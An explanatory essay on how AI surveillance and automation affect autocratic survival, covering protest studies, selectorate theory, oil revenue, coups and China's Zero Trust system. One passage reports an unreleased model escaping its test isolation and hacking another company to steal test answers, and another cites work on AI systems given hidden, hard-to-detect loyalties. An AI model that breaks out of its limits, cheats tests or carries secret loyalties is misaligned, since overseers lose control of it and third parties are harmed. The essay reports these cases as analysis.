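Surveillance can create opponents as well as find them. In Communist Poland, places with more secret police officers had more protests but less sabotage, according to Anselm Hager and Krzysztof Krakowski's *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* (2022). To test whether surveillance caused these differences, they used the assignment of Catholic priests who spied for the police, which they argue was unrelated to how rebellious a community already was. They conclude that widespread spying made people angry and gave them a reason to show their true loyalties.

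The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, did lasting damage. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) used administrative borders to compare areas with different numbers of spies. After reunification, people in areas with more spies trusted one another and public institutions less. They also had lower incomes, were more exposed to unemployment and were less likely to be self-employed.

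These effects could both weaken and protect a regime. Lower incomes leave a ruler with less to tax and hand out, but people who distrust their neighbours may find it harder to organise against him. Both countries used human informers, who betrayed colleagues and friends. Cameras may cause less resentment because they don't make people wonder which of their friends is informing on them.

Survey experiments in China suggest that people's reaction to surveillance depends on the technology and on what they know about its purpose. In 2023, Chen and Zhan asked 2,133 internet users, most of them young, about four kinds of surveillance. Everyone read about its benefits for public safety and pandemic control. Some also read that the state used it to monitor citizens, to repress people it saw as threats, or both. The examples came from state media and included the use of health codes to stop people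 withdrawing money from their bank accounts.

| Type of surveillance | Average support (1 to 4) | Fall after reading about both purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | 3.35 | 4% |
| Cameras in residential areas | 3.3 | 5.4% |
| Tracking of phone locations | 2.7 | 11.6% |
| Analysis of phone use | 2.2 | 12.6% |

Street cameras stayed popular even among people who had just read about repression. Reading only about repression generally reduced support more than reading only about monitoring, perhaps because respondents already knew the state was watching them.

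*Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Xu, Kostka and Cao, 2022) found a similar reaction to social credit, a group of Chinese schemes that reward or punish people based on their record of following rules. Among 750 college students, learning about its repressive potential significantly reduced support, while learning that it helped maintain order did not increase it. Most people are unlikely to hear about the repressive side from official sources, since only 2.8 percent of 650 state media articles on the system included anything negative, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*.

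Neither experiment measured protest, and someone who gives a lower score in an anonymous survey may never act on it. The young internet users in Chen and Zhan's samples may also differ from older and rural Chinese. Even so, software that screens a whole population for hidden opponents needs the phone data people least want the state to collect, while the street cameras that help police follow known suspects have wide support.

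## Does AI let rulers stop buying support?

AI may allow autocrats to spend less on ordinary people, but it gives them little reason to stop paying the insiders who could remove them. Surveillance lets autocrats arrest likely protesters instead of placating everyone, and a study of Chinese counties found signs of this. Revenue from AI could also one day make autocrats less dependent on taxpayers. That is still a prediction, which researchers can check only against earlier sources of revenue that didn't rely on taxpayers, above all oil.

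### Whom a ruler must pay

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two co-authors set out selectorate theory in 2003. According to the theory, a government's spending depends on how many supporters its leader needs, a group called the winning coalition. This coalition may be a few dozen officers in a junta, and it is about half the voters in a country that directly elects its president.

Suppose a ruler has $100 million to spend in a country of a million people, and that spending it on clinics and roads would be worth $300 to each person. If he needs only 1,000 supporters, he can give them $100,000 each, which is worth far more to them than the clinics and roads. If he needs 500,000, he can give them only $200 each, and they would rather have the clinics and roads. Rulers who need few supporters therefore favour private rewards, such as contracts and chances to take bribes, while those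 who need many provide more public goods, which benefit everyone.

Insiders also stay loyal because a ruler can replace them. A rival can offer a general a fortune to change sides, but may replace him with a friend after taking power. This risk is greatest where the coalition is small and the selectorate, the pool of people who could join it, is large. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, estimate that for a leader with the smallest type of coalition, the risk of removal after five years in office is less than a sixth of what it was in the first month. For leaders with the largest coalitions, the risk hardly changes. Nobody can count a dictator's essential supporters, so their index of coalition size is crude. It has five possible values and depends on questions such as whether the regime is military and whether parties compete.

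Many dictators pay for schools, pensions and hospitals, although this logic implies that they should give the public almost nothing. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith offer two reasons. People who live badly may revolt, and people without education, transport or reliable information produce little for the state to tax. A ruler could instead try to prevent revolt by restricting the press and public meetings, but those restrictions also make business harder and reduce his revenue. AI could weaken both reasons for spending on the public.

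### Arresting the few, spending less on the many

The political scientist Xu Xu explains in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* how surveillance could weaken the first. He starts by distinguishing radicals, who detest the regime enough to organise protests, from moderates, who are more numerous and easier to satisfy but may follow the radicals if life is bad enough. A protest succeeds only if both groups take part, and the ruler cannot tell them apart because everyone hides their views.

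A ruler can repress whole groups, but this provokes a backlash and damages the economy. Bribing radicals one by one is expensive, other people resent it, and either side can break the deal later. Arresting the radicals would be cheaper, but he does not know who they are. He therefore provides public goods, which keep moderates from joining the radicals. Better surveillance raises his chance of finding the radicals, and once it is good enough, he switches to arrests.

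Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler must spend $10 million a year on services to keep moderates from protesting. Looking for radicals and arresting them costs $4 million, and if the police miss them, unrest costs the ruler $20 million.

| Chance that police find the radicals | Expected cost of relying on arrests | Cost of public services | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $14 million | $10 million | Services |
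| 70% | $10 million | $10 million | Either |
| 90% | $6 million | $10 million | Arrests |

At 90 percent, the ruler saves $4 million and the public loses $10 million worth of services. He also accepts a 10 percent chance of unrest that the services would have prevented. Better surveillance can therefore make citizens worse off without making the ruler safer.

### The test in Chinese counties

Xu tested the theory on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance programme that China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. Its first phase connected population databases to ID scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a watch list booked a ticket to Beijing to deliver a petition, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop them. The second phase added street cameras and, later, facial recognition.

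The systems reached different places at different times, so Xu could use a difference-in-differences design, which takes the change in an outcome in places with the system and subtracts the change in places without it. For spending, he compared about 40 prefectures that had finished the first phase by 2005 with about 280 that finished later, using data from 1994 to 2007. For arrests, he compared 660 counties that piloted the cameras with other counties from 2006 to 2017, using a US congressional commission's list of political prisoners.

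| System | Outcome | Difference from other counties |
|---|---|---|
| Databases and ID tracking | Public security spending | 4 to 12% more |
| Databases and ID tracking | Welfare spending | 31 million yuan less |
| Databases and ID tracking | Agriculture spending | 10 million yuan less |
| Databases and ID tracking | Education spending | None detectable |
| Cameras | New political prisoners | About 0.1 more per county a year |
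| Cameras | Hospital beds | 2.4% fewer |
| Cameras | Grain output | 4.7% less |
| Cameras | School pupils, welfare centres | None detectable |

The average county had 0.13 new political prisoners a year, so the cameras nearly doubled the rate. This is about 60 extra prisoners a year across all the pilot counties, though the list surely misses many. By 2017 the difference had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or that dissidents had learned to hide.

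The evidence on welfare is weaker. Welfare spending still grew, but more slowly than elsewhere, and the data cover only two years after the first phase. The estimates in yuan also look too large. They put the rise in security spending at about 29 million yuan, or 12 percent, which implies that a typical county of half a million people was already spending about 500 yuan a head on security. That seems high for the time. A few rich districts may account for much of the effect.

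Counties might also have cut back on welfare to pay for more police. Xu rejects this explanation because the shortfall in other spending was about 60 percent larger than the rise in security spending. But that shortfall includes education, where the estimate is indistinguishable from zero. The shortfall in welfare alone roughly matches the rise in security spending, so officials may have moved funds without deciding that they no longer needed to placate the public.

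Crop output is also a doubtful measure of public goods, because the cameras went mainly to cities, and growing cities build on farmland. The number of hospital beds is a more convincing measure, but the effect on it is small.

Xu has good evidence that surveillance led to more repression, and weaker evidence that it led to less co-optation. Like the Chinese protest studies, his study is local, so it is little help in judging whether surveillance keeps a national regime in power. Xu limits his theory to stable dictatorships without large resource revenues, and most of the technology he studied was simpler than today's AI.

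More information could also help a ruler buy support more precisely. Xu describes how Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office in 2004, then distributed the list to officials through the Maisanta program. The earnings of those identified as opponents fell by 5 percent. A government that can match such a list to every subsidy and job application can reserve benefits for loyal families and get more obedience from the same budget.

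### Revenue without workers

A ruler who does not fear revolt still needs people to produce something he can tax. Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that advanced AI could end this dependence. In their view, states build schools, roads and reliable courts largely because productive citizens bring in revenue. If AI did the work more cheaply, they argue, that investment would no longer pay for itself, and governments could live on taxes from a few AI companies.

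The name "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have poorer and less free populations than their wealth would suggest. Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil because it keeps improving, does not run out and could replace officials and soldiers too. They propose watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while oil provides about 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. No government yet depends on revenue from AI as much as Saudi Arabia depends on revenue from oil.

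AI may be a less reliable source of income than oil. An AI model loses much of its value when a competitor releases a better or cheaper one, whereas oil keeps its value in the ground. The model's owner has to keep buying chips and paying engineers, and most of the gains may go to customers because of competition. A state could still earn a great deal if it controlled one of a few leading companies or the electricity and land they need.

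### What oil money buys

Researchers have disagreed about whether oil keeps autocracies in power. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo objected that earlier studies compared countries that differed in many ways besides oil. They followed each country over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no evidence that resource wealth prevented democracy.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that this was true only until the 1970s. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. They attribute the change to governments receiving more of the oil profits. A handful of Western companies had taken most of the profits until governments seized the companies' assets or forced better terms on them, mainly in the 1970s.

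If they are right, AI revenue will strengthen an autocrat only if his own government captures it. A ruler who rents AI from a foreign company may save on wages, but the profits go abroad, as oil profits did in the 1950s.

Oil money also seems to protect regimes mainly from other autocrats. Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2013), in *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival*, studied 114 countries from 1947 to 2007. When a country's oil income rose above its own average, its regime became less likely to lose power to a new dictatorship, but the country's chance of becoming a democracy did not measurably change. Countries with higher average oil income did democratise less often, though this could be due to other lasting differences between them.

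Oil income has a moderate effect on how long a regime survives. If the measure of oil income is a logarithm, as its range suggests, doubling that income cut the odds that another dictatorship would replace the regime by about a fifth. Such replacements happened in 2.4 percent of country-years, so the yearly risk would fall by about half a percentage point. A regime with a total yearly risk of losing power of 5 percent could then expect to last a little over 22 years instead of 20.

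Wright and colleagues also found that dictatorships spent more on their militaries as oil income rose, which may have deterred coups. As selectorate theory would predict, rulers with easy money kept buying support, in this case from the military.

Large oil revenues may also discourage mass movements. *Curving the Resource Curse* (2020) found that a little oil and gas revenue slightly raised the likelihood of a nonviolent campaign against an autocracy, while a lot brought it close to zero. A ruler can spend this money on handouts or police, so the pattern does not show whether people were content or afraid.

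Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimated how non-tax revenue affects individual leaders' risk of removal. Extra revenue of this kind worth 10 percent of GDP roughly halved the risk for a leader with a small coalition, and the same amount of oil income cut it by about 20 percent. But when they added foreign aid to the analysis, the effects of both oil and aid were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some leaders may also have become more secure without making their regimes more secure.

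### A new elite to pay

AI revenue depends on owners, executives and engineers, and a ruler who needs them has to keep them on his side. In the earlier example, the ruler had $100 million to split among 1,000 supporters. If he adds 250 people from the AI industry to his coalition, each person's share falls from $100,000 to $80,000 unless revenue grows by a quarter. Fast growth could pay for both groups, but the old insiders may still worry about losing influence to the new ones.

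Something similar has happened when autocracies opened their economies. Privatisation and foreign trade create business owners who do not owe their position to the party or the army. The political scientist José Kaire argues in *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (2026) that where established elites are strong, a dictator reassures them by cracking down on outsiders. Mexico's presidents, for example, repressed opposition groups they had long tolerated, to compensate party leaders whose influence the reforms threatened. Kaire finds that human rights abuses rose in about half of autocracies after they liberalised.

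Where established elites are weak, the ruler can use newcomers from the AI industry against them. Kaire sees China as a possible example. One of Xi Jinping's closest allies heads the commission that oversees science and technology, and the state promotes AI companies that share Xi's priorities while disciplining more independent entrepreneurs. Executives who owe their success to Xi could become an alternative base of support, though Kaire says nobody yet knows how far this has gone.

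Replacing members of the coalition can endanger a ruler while the change is under way. In Growth Lab's *#DevTalks* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita explained that rulers can pay insiders less to keep their support as they survive more reshuffles, because the insiders grow more confident of their place. If AI executives start to replace party bosses, that confidence disappears, and anyone who expects a purge has a reason to plot against the ruler first.

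The newcomers' bargaining power depends on how easily the ruler could do without them. They command no troops, and a government can seize a data centre, as governments have seized oil wells. But the engineers who would build the next model can emigrate, so a ruler who treats them badly may soon be left with outdated technology.

### Longer rule or harsher rule

Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how differently autocrats can treat their people without losing power. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, according to figures that Drago and Laine quote from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Yet Sultan Qaboos ruled Oman from 1970 until his death in 2020,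 and Teodoro Obiang, who seized power in Equatorial Guinea in 1979, was still president more than forty years later.

Eibl and Hertog argue that credible threats of revolt push resource-rich rulers to build welfare states. Drago and Laine doubt that rulers would remain so generous with advanced AI, because a ruler who could detect and defeat any revolt would no longer need to prevent one by funding hospitals. Their fear is reasonable, but it is mainly about how people would live rather than how long regimes would last, since Obiang's long rule suggests that a regime can already last for decades while providing very little.

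Repression does not reliably prolong a leader's rule either. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that repression, measured by torture, killings, disappearances and political imprisonment, had no detectable effect on how long leaders stayed in office. This is weak evidence, since leaders in danger of losing power tend to repress more.

A ruler can use better surveillance to become safer or to save money. Suppose surveillance cuts the risk of a popular uprising by a quarter, from 0.85% a year to 0.64%, as in the generous reading of the Chinese protest data. If he then lets public services decline until discontent raises that risk by a third, it returns to 0.85%. His people have fewer services and more political prisoners than before, and he has more money, which he could spend on preventing a coup.

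Ceauşescu rationed food and heating in the 1980s to repay Romania's foreign debt, while his secret police watched for dissent. The regime survived most of a decade of shortages before it fell in 1989.

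## Can AI free a ruler from generals and officials?

The army changed sides the day after a crowd jeered at Ceauşescu, and his secret police could not save him. To avoid the same fate, rulers can use AI to keep a closer watch on the people they depend on, or to try to replace them. So far, AI has mainly helped rulers watch junior officials, who could not stage a coup anyway. Doing without soldiers would matter much more, because coups are the most common way autocracies end, but the ruler would then depend on the people who run the machines that replace the soldiers.

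### Able generals and safe ones

The officers who could stage a coup have weapons, access to the palace and a good idea of the ruler's routine. Capable officers are more dangerous, since a general who can plan a campaign can also plan a coup. Rulers must therefore choose between able subordinates who could overthrow them and weak ones who could not, a choice political scientists call the loyalty–competence trade-off. Gunitsky quotes the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote that dictators preferred "crackpots and fools" because their mediocrity guaranteed their loyalty.

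Suppose, with invented numbers, that an able general has a 10 percent chance of overthrowing the ruler in a given year and would lose one war in five, while a weak general has a 2 percent chance and would lose half. If the ruler also loses power whenever he loses a war, his yearly risk is roughly the chance of a coup plus the chance of losing a war that year.

| Situation | Risk with the able general | Risk with the weak general |
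|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of war | 12% | 7% |
| 50% chance of war | 20% | 27% |
| 10% chance of war, and monitoring stops three-quarters of coups | 4.5% | 5.5% |

A weak general is the safer choice for a ruler unless the ruler expects war. China's leaders seem to have reasoned similarly. Daniel Mattingly, in *How the Party Commands the Gun* (2024), studied more than 10,000 appointments in the Chinese military and found that leaders favoured loyalists when the main threat was domestic and competent officers when it was foreign.

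Rulers also try to make coups harder regardless of who commands the army, a practice known as coup-proofing. They set up presidential guards and militarised police to counterbalance the regular army, or hire soldiers with no local allies. According to Gunitsky, Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid an American contractor's company half a billion dollars in 2011 for a battalion of foreign soldiers to put down internal revolts.

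Coup-proofing can provoke coup attempts. Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) uses data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. She finds that coups are less likely to succeed where other armed forces balance the army, but that officers' resentment of these forces can lead to new attempts.

### Watching subordinates or replacing them

In their October 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay *The AI Autocrat*, Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier argue that AI seems to offer autocrats two ways out of the trade-off. A ruler could monitor subordinates so closely that even able ones would not dare to plot, as in the last row of the table. Software can detect changes in an official's spending or pattern of meetings, for example. Or the ruler could give subordinates' work to machines, which is the ambition behind the Emirati plan and the Russian minister's remark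 about officials.

Russian television shows why a ruler might want to replace staff with AI. In March 2022 Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at the state broadcaster Channel One, ran onto the set of the evening news with a sign against the invasion of Ukraine. Margarita Simonyan, the head of RT, later said that some of her network's presenters did not exist, and that they need no salary and won't get arrested.

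Ovsyannikova, though, was an editor, not a presenter. A generated broadcast has no presenter who might embarrass the regime and no set for an editor to run onto, but someone still has to approve the script and could change it.

### Zero Trust

China's anti-corruption system Zero Trust is the best-documented attempt to monitor officials with AI. The Chinese Academy of Sciences developed it with the Communist Party's disciplinary bodies. According to Stephen Chen's 2019 newspaper report *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off*, it used protected government databases to map officials' social relationships. It looked for events such as a jump in savings, a new car or a bid for a government contract in a relative's name, and estimated the chance that they involved corruption. It alerted the authorities when the estimate passed a set level. It could also use satellite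 images to check whether a funded village road had been built.

Some of the roughly 8,700 officials the system had caught since 2012 went to prison, but most received a warning or a minor punishment and kept their jobs. One of its developers said a superior could use an early alert to talk an official out of something worse.

Zero Trust operated in only 30 counties and cities, about 1 percent of the country, mostly poor places far from the centres of power. A researcher on the project said the limited rollout was meant to avoid large-scale resistance from bureaucrats. The system also remained a small part of the party's campaign against corruption. According to China Leadership Monitor, the authorities punished a record 621,000 people for disciplinary offences in 2018. One percent of that total is about 6,200 people, while Zero Trust caught fewer than 1,500 a year.

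By the time of Chen's report, three local governments in Hunan province had switched the system off. A disciplinary official in Ningxiang, which still used it, said he was under enormous pressure. In Xiushui county, Jiangxi province, officials objected that no law allowed a machine to search sensitive databases. Nobody there had wanted to hand over data, though a party official said they usually complied "with a bit of pressure".

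Gunitsky concludes that Zero Trust probably worked too well for the liking of the officials it monitored. This is plausible, but it relies largely on unnamed researchers, and the governments that gave up the system did not explain why. Its technical faults might also have led them to drop it. Investigators could not see how the system had reached its conclusions, so they had to check each case themselves.

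Local resistance did not end the use of AI against corruption. *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (Kam, 2025) describes a newer campaign that uses tools such as the language model DeepSeek. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* reports that in January 2025 investigators in Zhejiang province detained Feng Jiang, an administrator of state assets, after AI flagged several tenders. He had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan from bidders to bribe the people reviewing their bids. Officials may find it easier to tolerate a program that checks tenders than one that searches their families' bank accounts.

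Zero Trust needed data and cooperation from the people it was supposed to catch, which is a problem for a ruler. A strong central government can force a poor county to comply, but it has less power over a defence ministry, whose records an investigator would need to uncover a military plot.

### The watchers under watch

Monitoring seems to have worked better on grid managers, the street-level agents who watch Chinese neighbourhoods. Each grid contains 100 to 300 households, and official plans would require as many as 1.4 million managers, according to *Grid Managers, the Moral Logic of Guan, and State–Society Dynamics in China*. Their superiors cannot easily tell whether they do the job. Patrols are tedious and confronting an angry resident can be risky, so a manager may prefer to stay at home and invent a report.

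The sociologist Han Zhang calls China's surveillance system a "two-layer panopticon", after a prison design in which one guard can see into every cell and prisoners never know whether he is looking. The government uses one layer, made up of cameras and social media monitoring, to watch citizens, and the other to watch its own agents. According to the Population Studies and Training Center, grid workers carry phones that report their location and must upload live photographs to show they are on patrol. Some cities also use body cameras and AI "smart platforms" that combine the reports.

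Zhang's team used 51,611 procurement contracts to trace which cities had bought each kind of surveillance. Cities where agents were tracked had fewer protests, and the difference was statistically significant. Zhang argues that surveillance of agents and surveillance of the public can each reduce protest without the other, and that they may also strengthen each other. Monitoring agents at work also appeals to rulers because it costs less than surveillance of the whole population and the public objects to it less.

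A statistically significant fall in protests may still be small, and cities that buy tracking systems may also manage their staff better in other ways. It is also easier for agents to satisfy the system than to do the job. A photograph can show that an agent stood outside a flat, but not that he calmed the tenant who was planning a march. If agents start spending their time on what the system records, the link between tracking and fewer protests could weaken.

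Even if the whole effect is real, it concerns uprisings. A grid worker who shirks makes a protest slightly more likely, but he has no troops to use to overthrow the ruler.

### Watching the generals

The same methods could in principle also work on people who command troops. Chen reported that a cloud system in Guizhou province already showed the location and status of every police officer. A ruler could track his generals' phones, compare their meetings with their official diaries and look for unexplained money.

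Senior officers, like the contacts of known activists, are a small group in which threats are probably fairly common. Suppose 2 of a country's 200 senior officers are plotting, and software correctly classifies 95 percent of plotters and 95 percent of loyal officers. It will flag about two plotters and ten loyal officers, so about one in six flagged officers is plotting.

Mistakes about generals are more dangerous to a ruler than mistakes about ordinary citizens, though. A wrongly detained shopkeeper can do little to the regime, but an innocent general who hears that he is on a list has a division he could use against it. If the ruler purges all twelve officers, the other 188 learn that loyalty does not protect them, and some who had never considered a coup may decide to act before they are accused too. He could keep the list secret while he investigates, but the security chief who holds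 it would then know which generals the ruler distrusts, and could warn them or recruit them.

Monitoring might still make coups rarer. Plotters have to find out who would join them, and fewer officers will risk that first conversation if every phone call and dinner leaves a record. Monitoring could also reduce the damage from coup-proofing, if a ruler who could track his commanders' movements were willing to let them train together. No study has yet measured either effect.

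### Orders that nobody carries out

Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, points out that rulers who use AI to identify threats still rely on coercion to remove them, and that the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey. In the delivery business, the "last mile" is the final stretch to the customer's door, which is expensive even when long-distance shipping is cheap. AI can give a police commander the name of every person in a square, but the commander still needs police officers to clear the square.

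In June 2023 the Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent an armed column towards Moscow. Most of the soldiers along its route let it pass, and better cameras would not have changed their decision, because the column was already easy to see from the air and on social media. It stopped only when Prigozhin made a deal.

AI can make disobedience riskier. A superior can use body camera footage to identify an officer who lowered his baton and dismiss him the next day. In the defection inequality, monitoring raises *C*, the loss an insider can expect if he opposes a regime that survives. But the threat of punishment works only while enough people are willing to carry it out. If one officer in twenty refuses an order, the rest can arrest him, but if half refuse, the ruler has nobody to send after them and the record of their disobedience is no use to him. The officers may later use that record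 to prove that they joined the revolution before it succeeded.

Whether soldiers obey therefore matters most in a large crisis. Democracy Digest summarises an argument by Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright that mass protest has become the most significant threat to the typical autocracy. If they are right, generals remain central to a regime's survival even where few of them plan coups, because protesters usually win when the army refuses to shoot.

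### The new guard

Machines that do the work themselves would weaken Lian's objection, because a drone has no relatives in the crowd. Gunitsky and Schneier argue that the ruler would then depend instead on the engineers and data scientists who build, maintain and retrain the AI systems. They call these people "digital praetorians", after the Praetorian Guard, which protected Roman emperors and later sold the throne to the highest bidder.

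The engineers' power comes from controlling what the ruler sees. They can change which threats the system flags, whose posts it suppresses and whom the police arrest. During a march like Prigozhin's, a few of them could delay alerts by several hours or let a recognition system fail along one road. The ruler might not find out until afterwards, since he cannot judge their work himself. They could help remove him without attacking him, as the Praetorian Guard did when it deserted Nero for a rival.

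Russia has treated its programmers as essential. When many left after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government offered the rest deferments from conscription and cheaper mortgages, and exempted their firms from taxes. It also excused IT workers from the mobilisation that September. Gunitsky and Schneier reason that a regime has to keep the whole profession happy because it can't tell in advance which few engineers it will need. But any country at war would want to keep its programmers, so the concessions show that engineers have bargaining power, not that the Kremlin fears betrayal.

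Many of these engineers also work for private companies. In *Securing Authoritarian Capitalism in the Digital Age*, Huang and Tsai (2022) argue that autocracies must either buy surveillance technology from foreigners or let private entrepreneurs into a strategic industry, as China did. If the suppliers are foreign, the engineers may answer partly to another government.

A ruler could apply coup-proofing to engineers by requiring two of them to approve every change to a system. Suppose ten engineers can each secretly alter the system, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of betraying the ruler in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 18 percent. If every change needs two approvals, at least two engineers must betray the ruler to sabotage the system, and the chance of that is 1.6 percent. In practice their decisions would not be independent, because colleagues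 talk and share the same grievances. Like dividing an army in two, a two-person rule protects a ruler well against a lone saboteur but poorly against a conspiracy.

### When few people are needed

Lian's objection depends on how many people are needed to use force, and Gunitsky and Schneier's depends on how many are needed to run the software. Both numbers could fall. The forum essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* describes a hypothetical in which power rests on tens or hundreds of technology leaders and between a thousand and a hundred thousand engineers. A ruler would still have to keep a sizeable coalition loyal, though one far smaller than an army.

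Armed drones that selected and attacked targets with little human help would make a ruler much less dependent on soldiers' willingness to shoot. Refusal protects crowds because it spreads from one soldier to the next, and it would be less likely to spread to a small group of operators far from the street. A regime would still need people to load, repair and guard the machines, and perhaps to hold buildings and make arrests. But mechanics in a depot do not have to decide whether to shoot anyone, and a ruler could pay them well.

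The engineers are harder to do without. Gunitsky's argument depends on the assumption that AI systems will not run themselves in the foreseeable future, though he mentions a prominent researcher who told him they soon would. If AI comes to maintain and inspect other AI, a ruler will no longer need to understand an engineer's code to check it. He could use a second system to check whether anyone had tampered with the first.

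The ruler would then have to trust the second system and whoever trained it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI workers could be loyal to a single leader, but also that someone could give them secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Someone with the authority to change the model can in effect change the loyalty of every machine that runs it, whereas a general who wanted to turn an army had to persuade its officers one at a time.

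An AI system can also act against a ruler's wishes when nobody has betrayed him. Schneier and Barath Raghavan recount that in July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model, which was supposed to take a hacking test in isolation, got onto the internet and broke into another company to steal the answers. It was trying to complete its task, but in a way its developers had not wanted. A ruler who told such a system to prevent disorder would have reason to worry about how it might interpret the instruction.

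Automation therefore weakens the objection about engineers less than it weakens the other one. The ruler depends on only a handful of engineers, but each of them becomes more dangerous to the ruler.

The transition is also risky, because a ruler who plans to replace his generals needs them until the machines work, and they can see what he is building. An automated force under his personal command would resemble the personal armed forces that Geddes and colleagues linked to interference with army promotions. Officers who understand this have a reason to attempt a coup before the force is ready, as De Bruin's findings on new guard units suggest.

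Coups account for about 1.75 percentage points of a regime's 5 percent yearly risk of ending. If the project doubled the coup risk for five years, the chance of the regime falling in that period would rise from roughly 23 to 29 percent. Whether the ruler ends up safer depends on how much danger from coups and sabotage remains afterward.

| Yearly risk from coups and sabotage after five years | Regime's expected life |
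|---|---|
| None | 26 years |
| Half the old coup risk | 21 years |
| Same as the old coup risk | 18 years |

Without the project, the regime could expect to last 20 years. The possible gain is larger than any plausible gain from better propaganda or fewer protests. But a ruler who replaced disloyal generals with equally disloyal engineers would end up worse off.

### Officials who refuse

Disobedient officials can also protect a democracy. Maria Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, calls civil servants a neglected source of democratic resilience. Officials can delay, leak or refuse to carry out abusive orders partly because politicians do not know exactly what officials think or do. Governments now collect more data on their own staff, and AI can combine records once kept in separate systems. Nagawa argues that illiberal leaders can use this data to identify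 and punish disloyal officials on a large scale, and that the laws protecting officials need updating.

This matters most while an elected leader is trying to escape the limits on his power. He needs tax inspectors to harass a newspaper, prosecutors to charge a rival and election officials to bend the rules. If enough of them stall or refuse, he may fail to rig the next election in time and lose it. *State First* finds that good bureaucracies help democracies survive, which fits this argument, but it does not show that such refusals are the reason.

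The United States has some of the tools, but how officials use them is less clear. In April 2026 the federal government listed 3,611 current or planned uses of AI, 70 percent more than in the last year of the Biden administration. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier report in *AI Use by the US Government* (2026) that one health department office hired the company Palantir to scan grant applications for signs that they conflicted with the administration's ideology. Democracy Forward, an advocacy group critical of the administration, reports in *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions Without Proper Guardrails* that IT staff at the State Department described software that records employees' keystrokes. Employees expected the records to go into AI tools, but the group had found no official account of how anyone would analyse them.

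Sanders and Schneier add that objections to the grant scanner are really objections to the policy, since agencies are supposed to follow presidential orders. Their point applies to Nagawa's argument too. Civil servants who stall an elected government may be defending the constitution, or they may dislike the voters' choice. The officials who resisted Zero Trust also used their autonomy, in some cases probably to keep stealing.

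Replacing officials with AI would reduce a ruler's dependence on them more than monitoring them would. Schneier on Security's *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* observes that a president's orders often have no real effect until they change what public servants do. Thousands of people have to read, interpret and act on a new order, and any of them may object. If AI agents did their jobs, a leader could alter every decision by changing one set of instructions.

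Designers could preserve some of the resistance that generals and officials offered by having AI agents refuse illegal orders. Davidson (2026), in *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, points out that how developers translate the law into rules for the system then becomes critical, and that legal orders can also produce intolerable outcomes. In a democracy with independent courts, people could argue about those rules in public. An established autocrat writes the laws himself, so an agent that refused only illegal orders would do little to restrain him.

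## Have autocracies with more digital control lasted longer?

Since 2000, autocracies that controlled the internet more tightly have fallen less often than others. But it is doubtful that this control kept them in power, because regimes did not become detectably less likely to fall when they tightened it. The main study covers censorship, online monitoring and internet shutdowns up to 2017, so it is only a rough guide to what newer AI will do.

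### From ten years to twenty-five

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) reports that the typical dictatorship ruled for about ten years between 1946 and 2000, and for almost 25 years since then. It defines digital repression as the use of the internet, social media and AI to repress citizens and keep political control. In a *Foreign Affairs* article summarised by Democracy Digest, the same political scientists link the longer lifespans to rulers' use of new technology.

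Lifespans can also lengthen when regimes are no safer than before. Many autocracies began at independence in the 1950s and 1960s. One founded in 1960 could have ruled for at most 15 years by 1975 but 55 by 2015, even if its yearly risk of falling never changed. The end of the Cold War also removed many weak regimes that had relied on Soviet or American support, and those still in power in 2000 had already survived without it. Military regimes, which seldom last long, had also become rarer.

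The yearly risk of falling is a better measure because it does not automatically grow as regimes get older. Roughly 5 percent of autocracies fell each year between 1946 and 2000, compared with 3.8 percent from 2001 to 2017, when regimes toppled by foreign armies are left out of the later figure. At those rates, a regime would last 20 years on average in the earlier period and 26 in the later one. Autocracies did become less likely to fall, but by much less than the jump from 10 years to 25 suggests.

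Frantz and colleagues also give the share of regimes that fell to coups and to protests in each period. Multiplying those shares by the yearly risk gives a rough idea of where the improvement came from:

| How the regime ended | Yearly risk, 1946–2000 | Yearly risk, 2001–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Popular uprising | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| All other routes | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Total | 5.0% | 3.8% |

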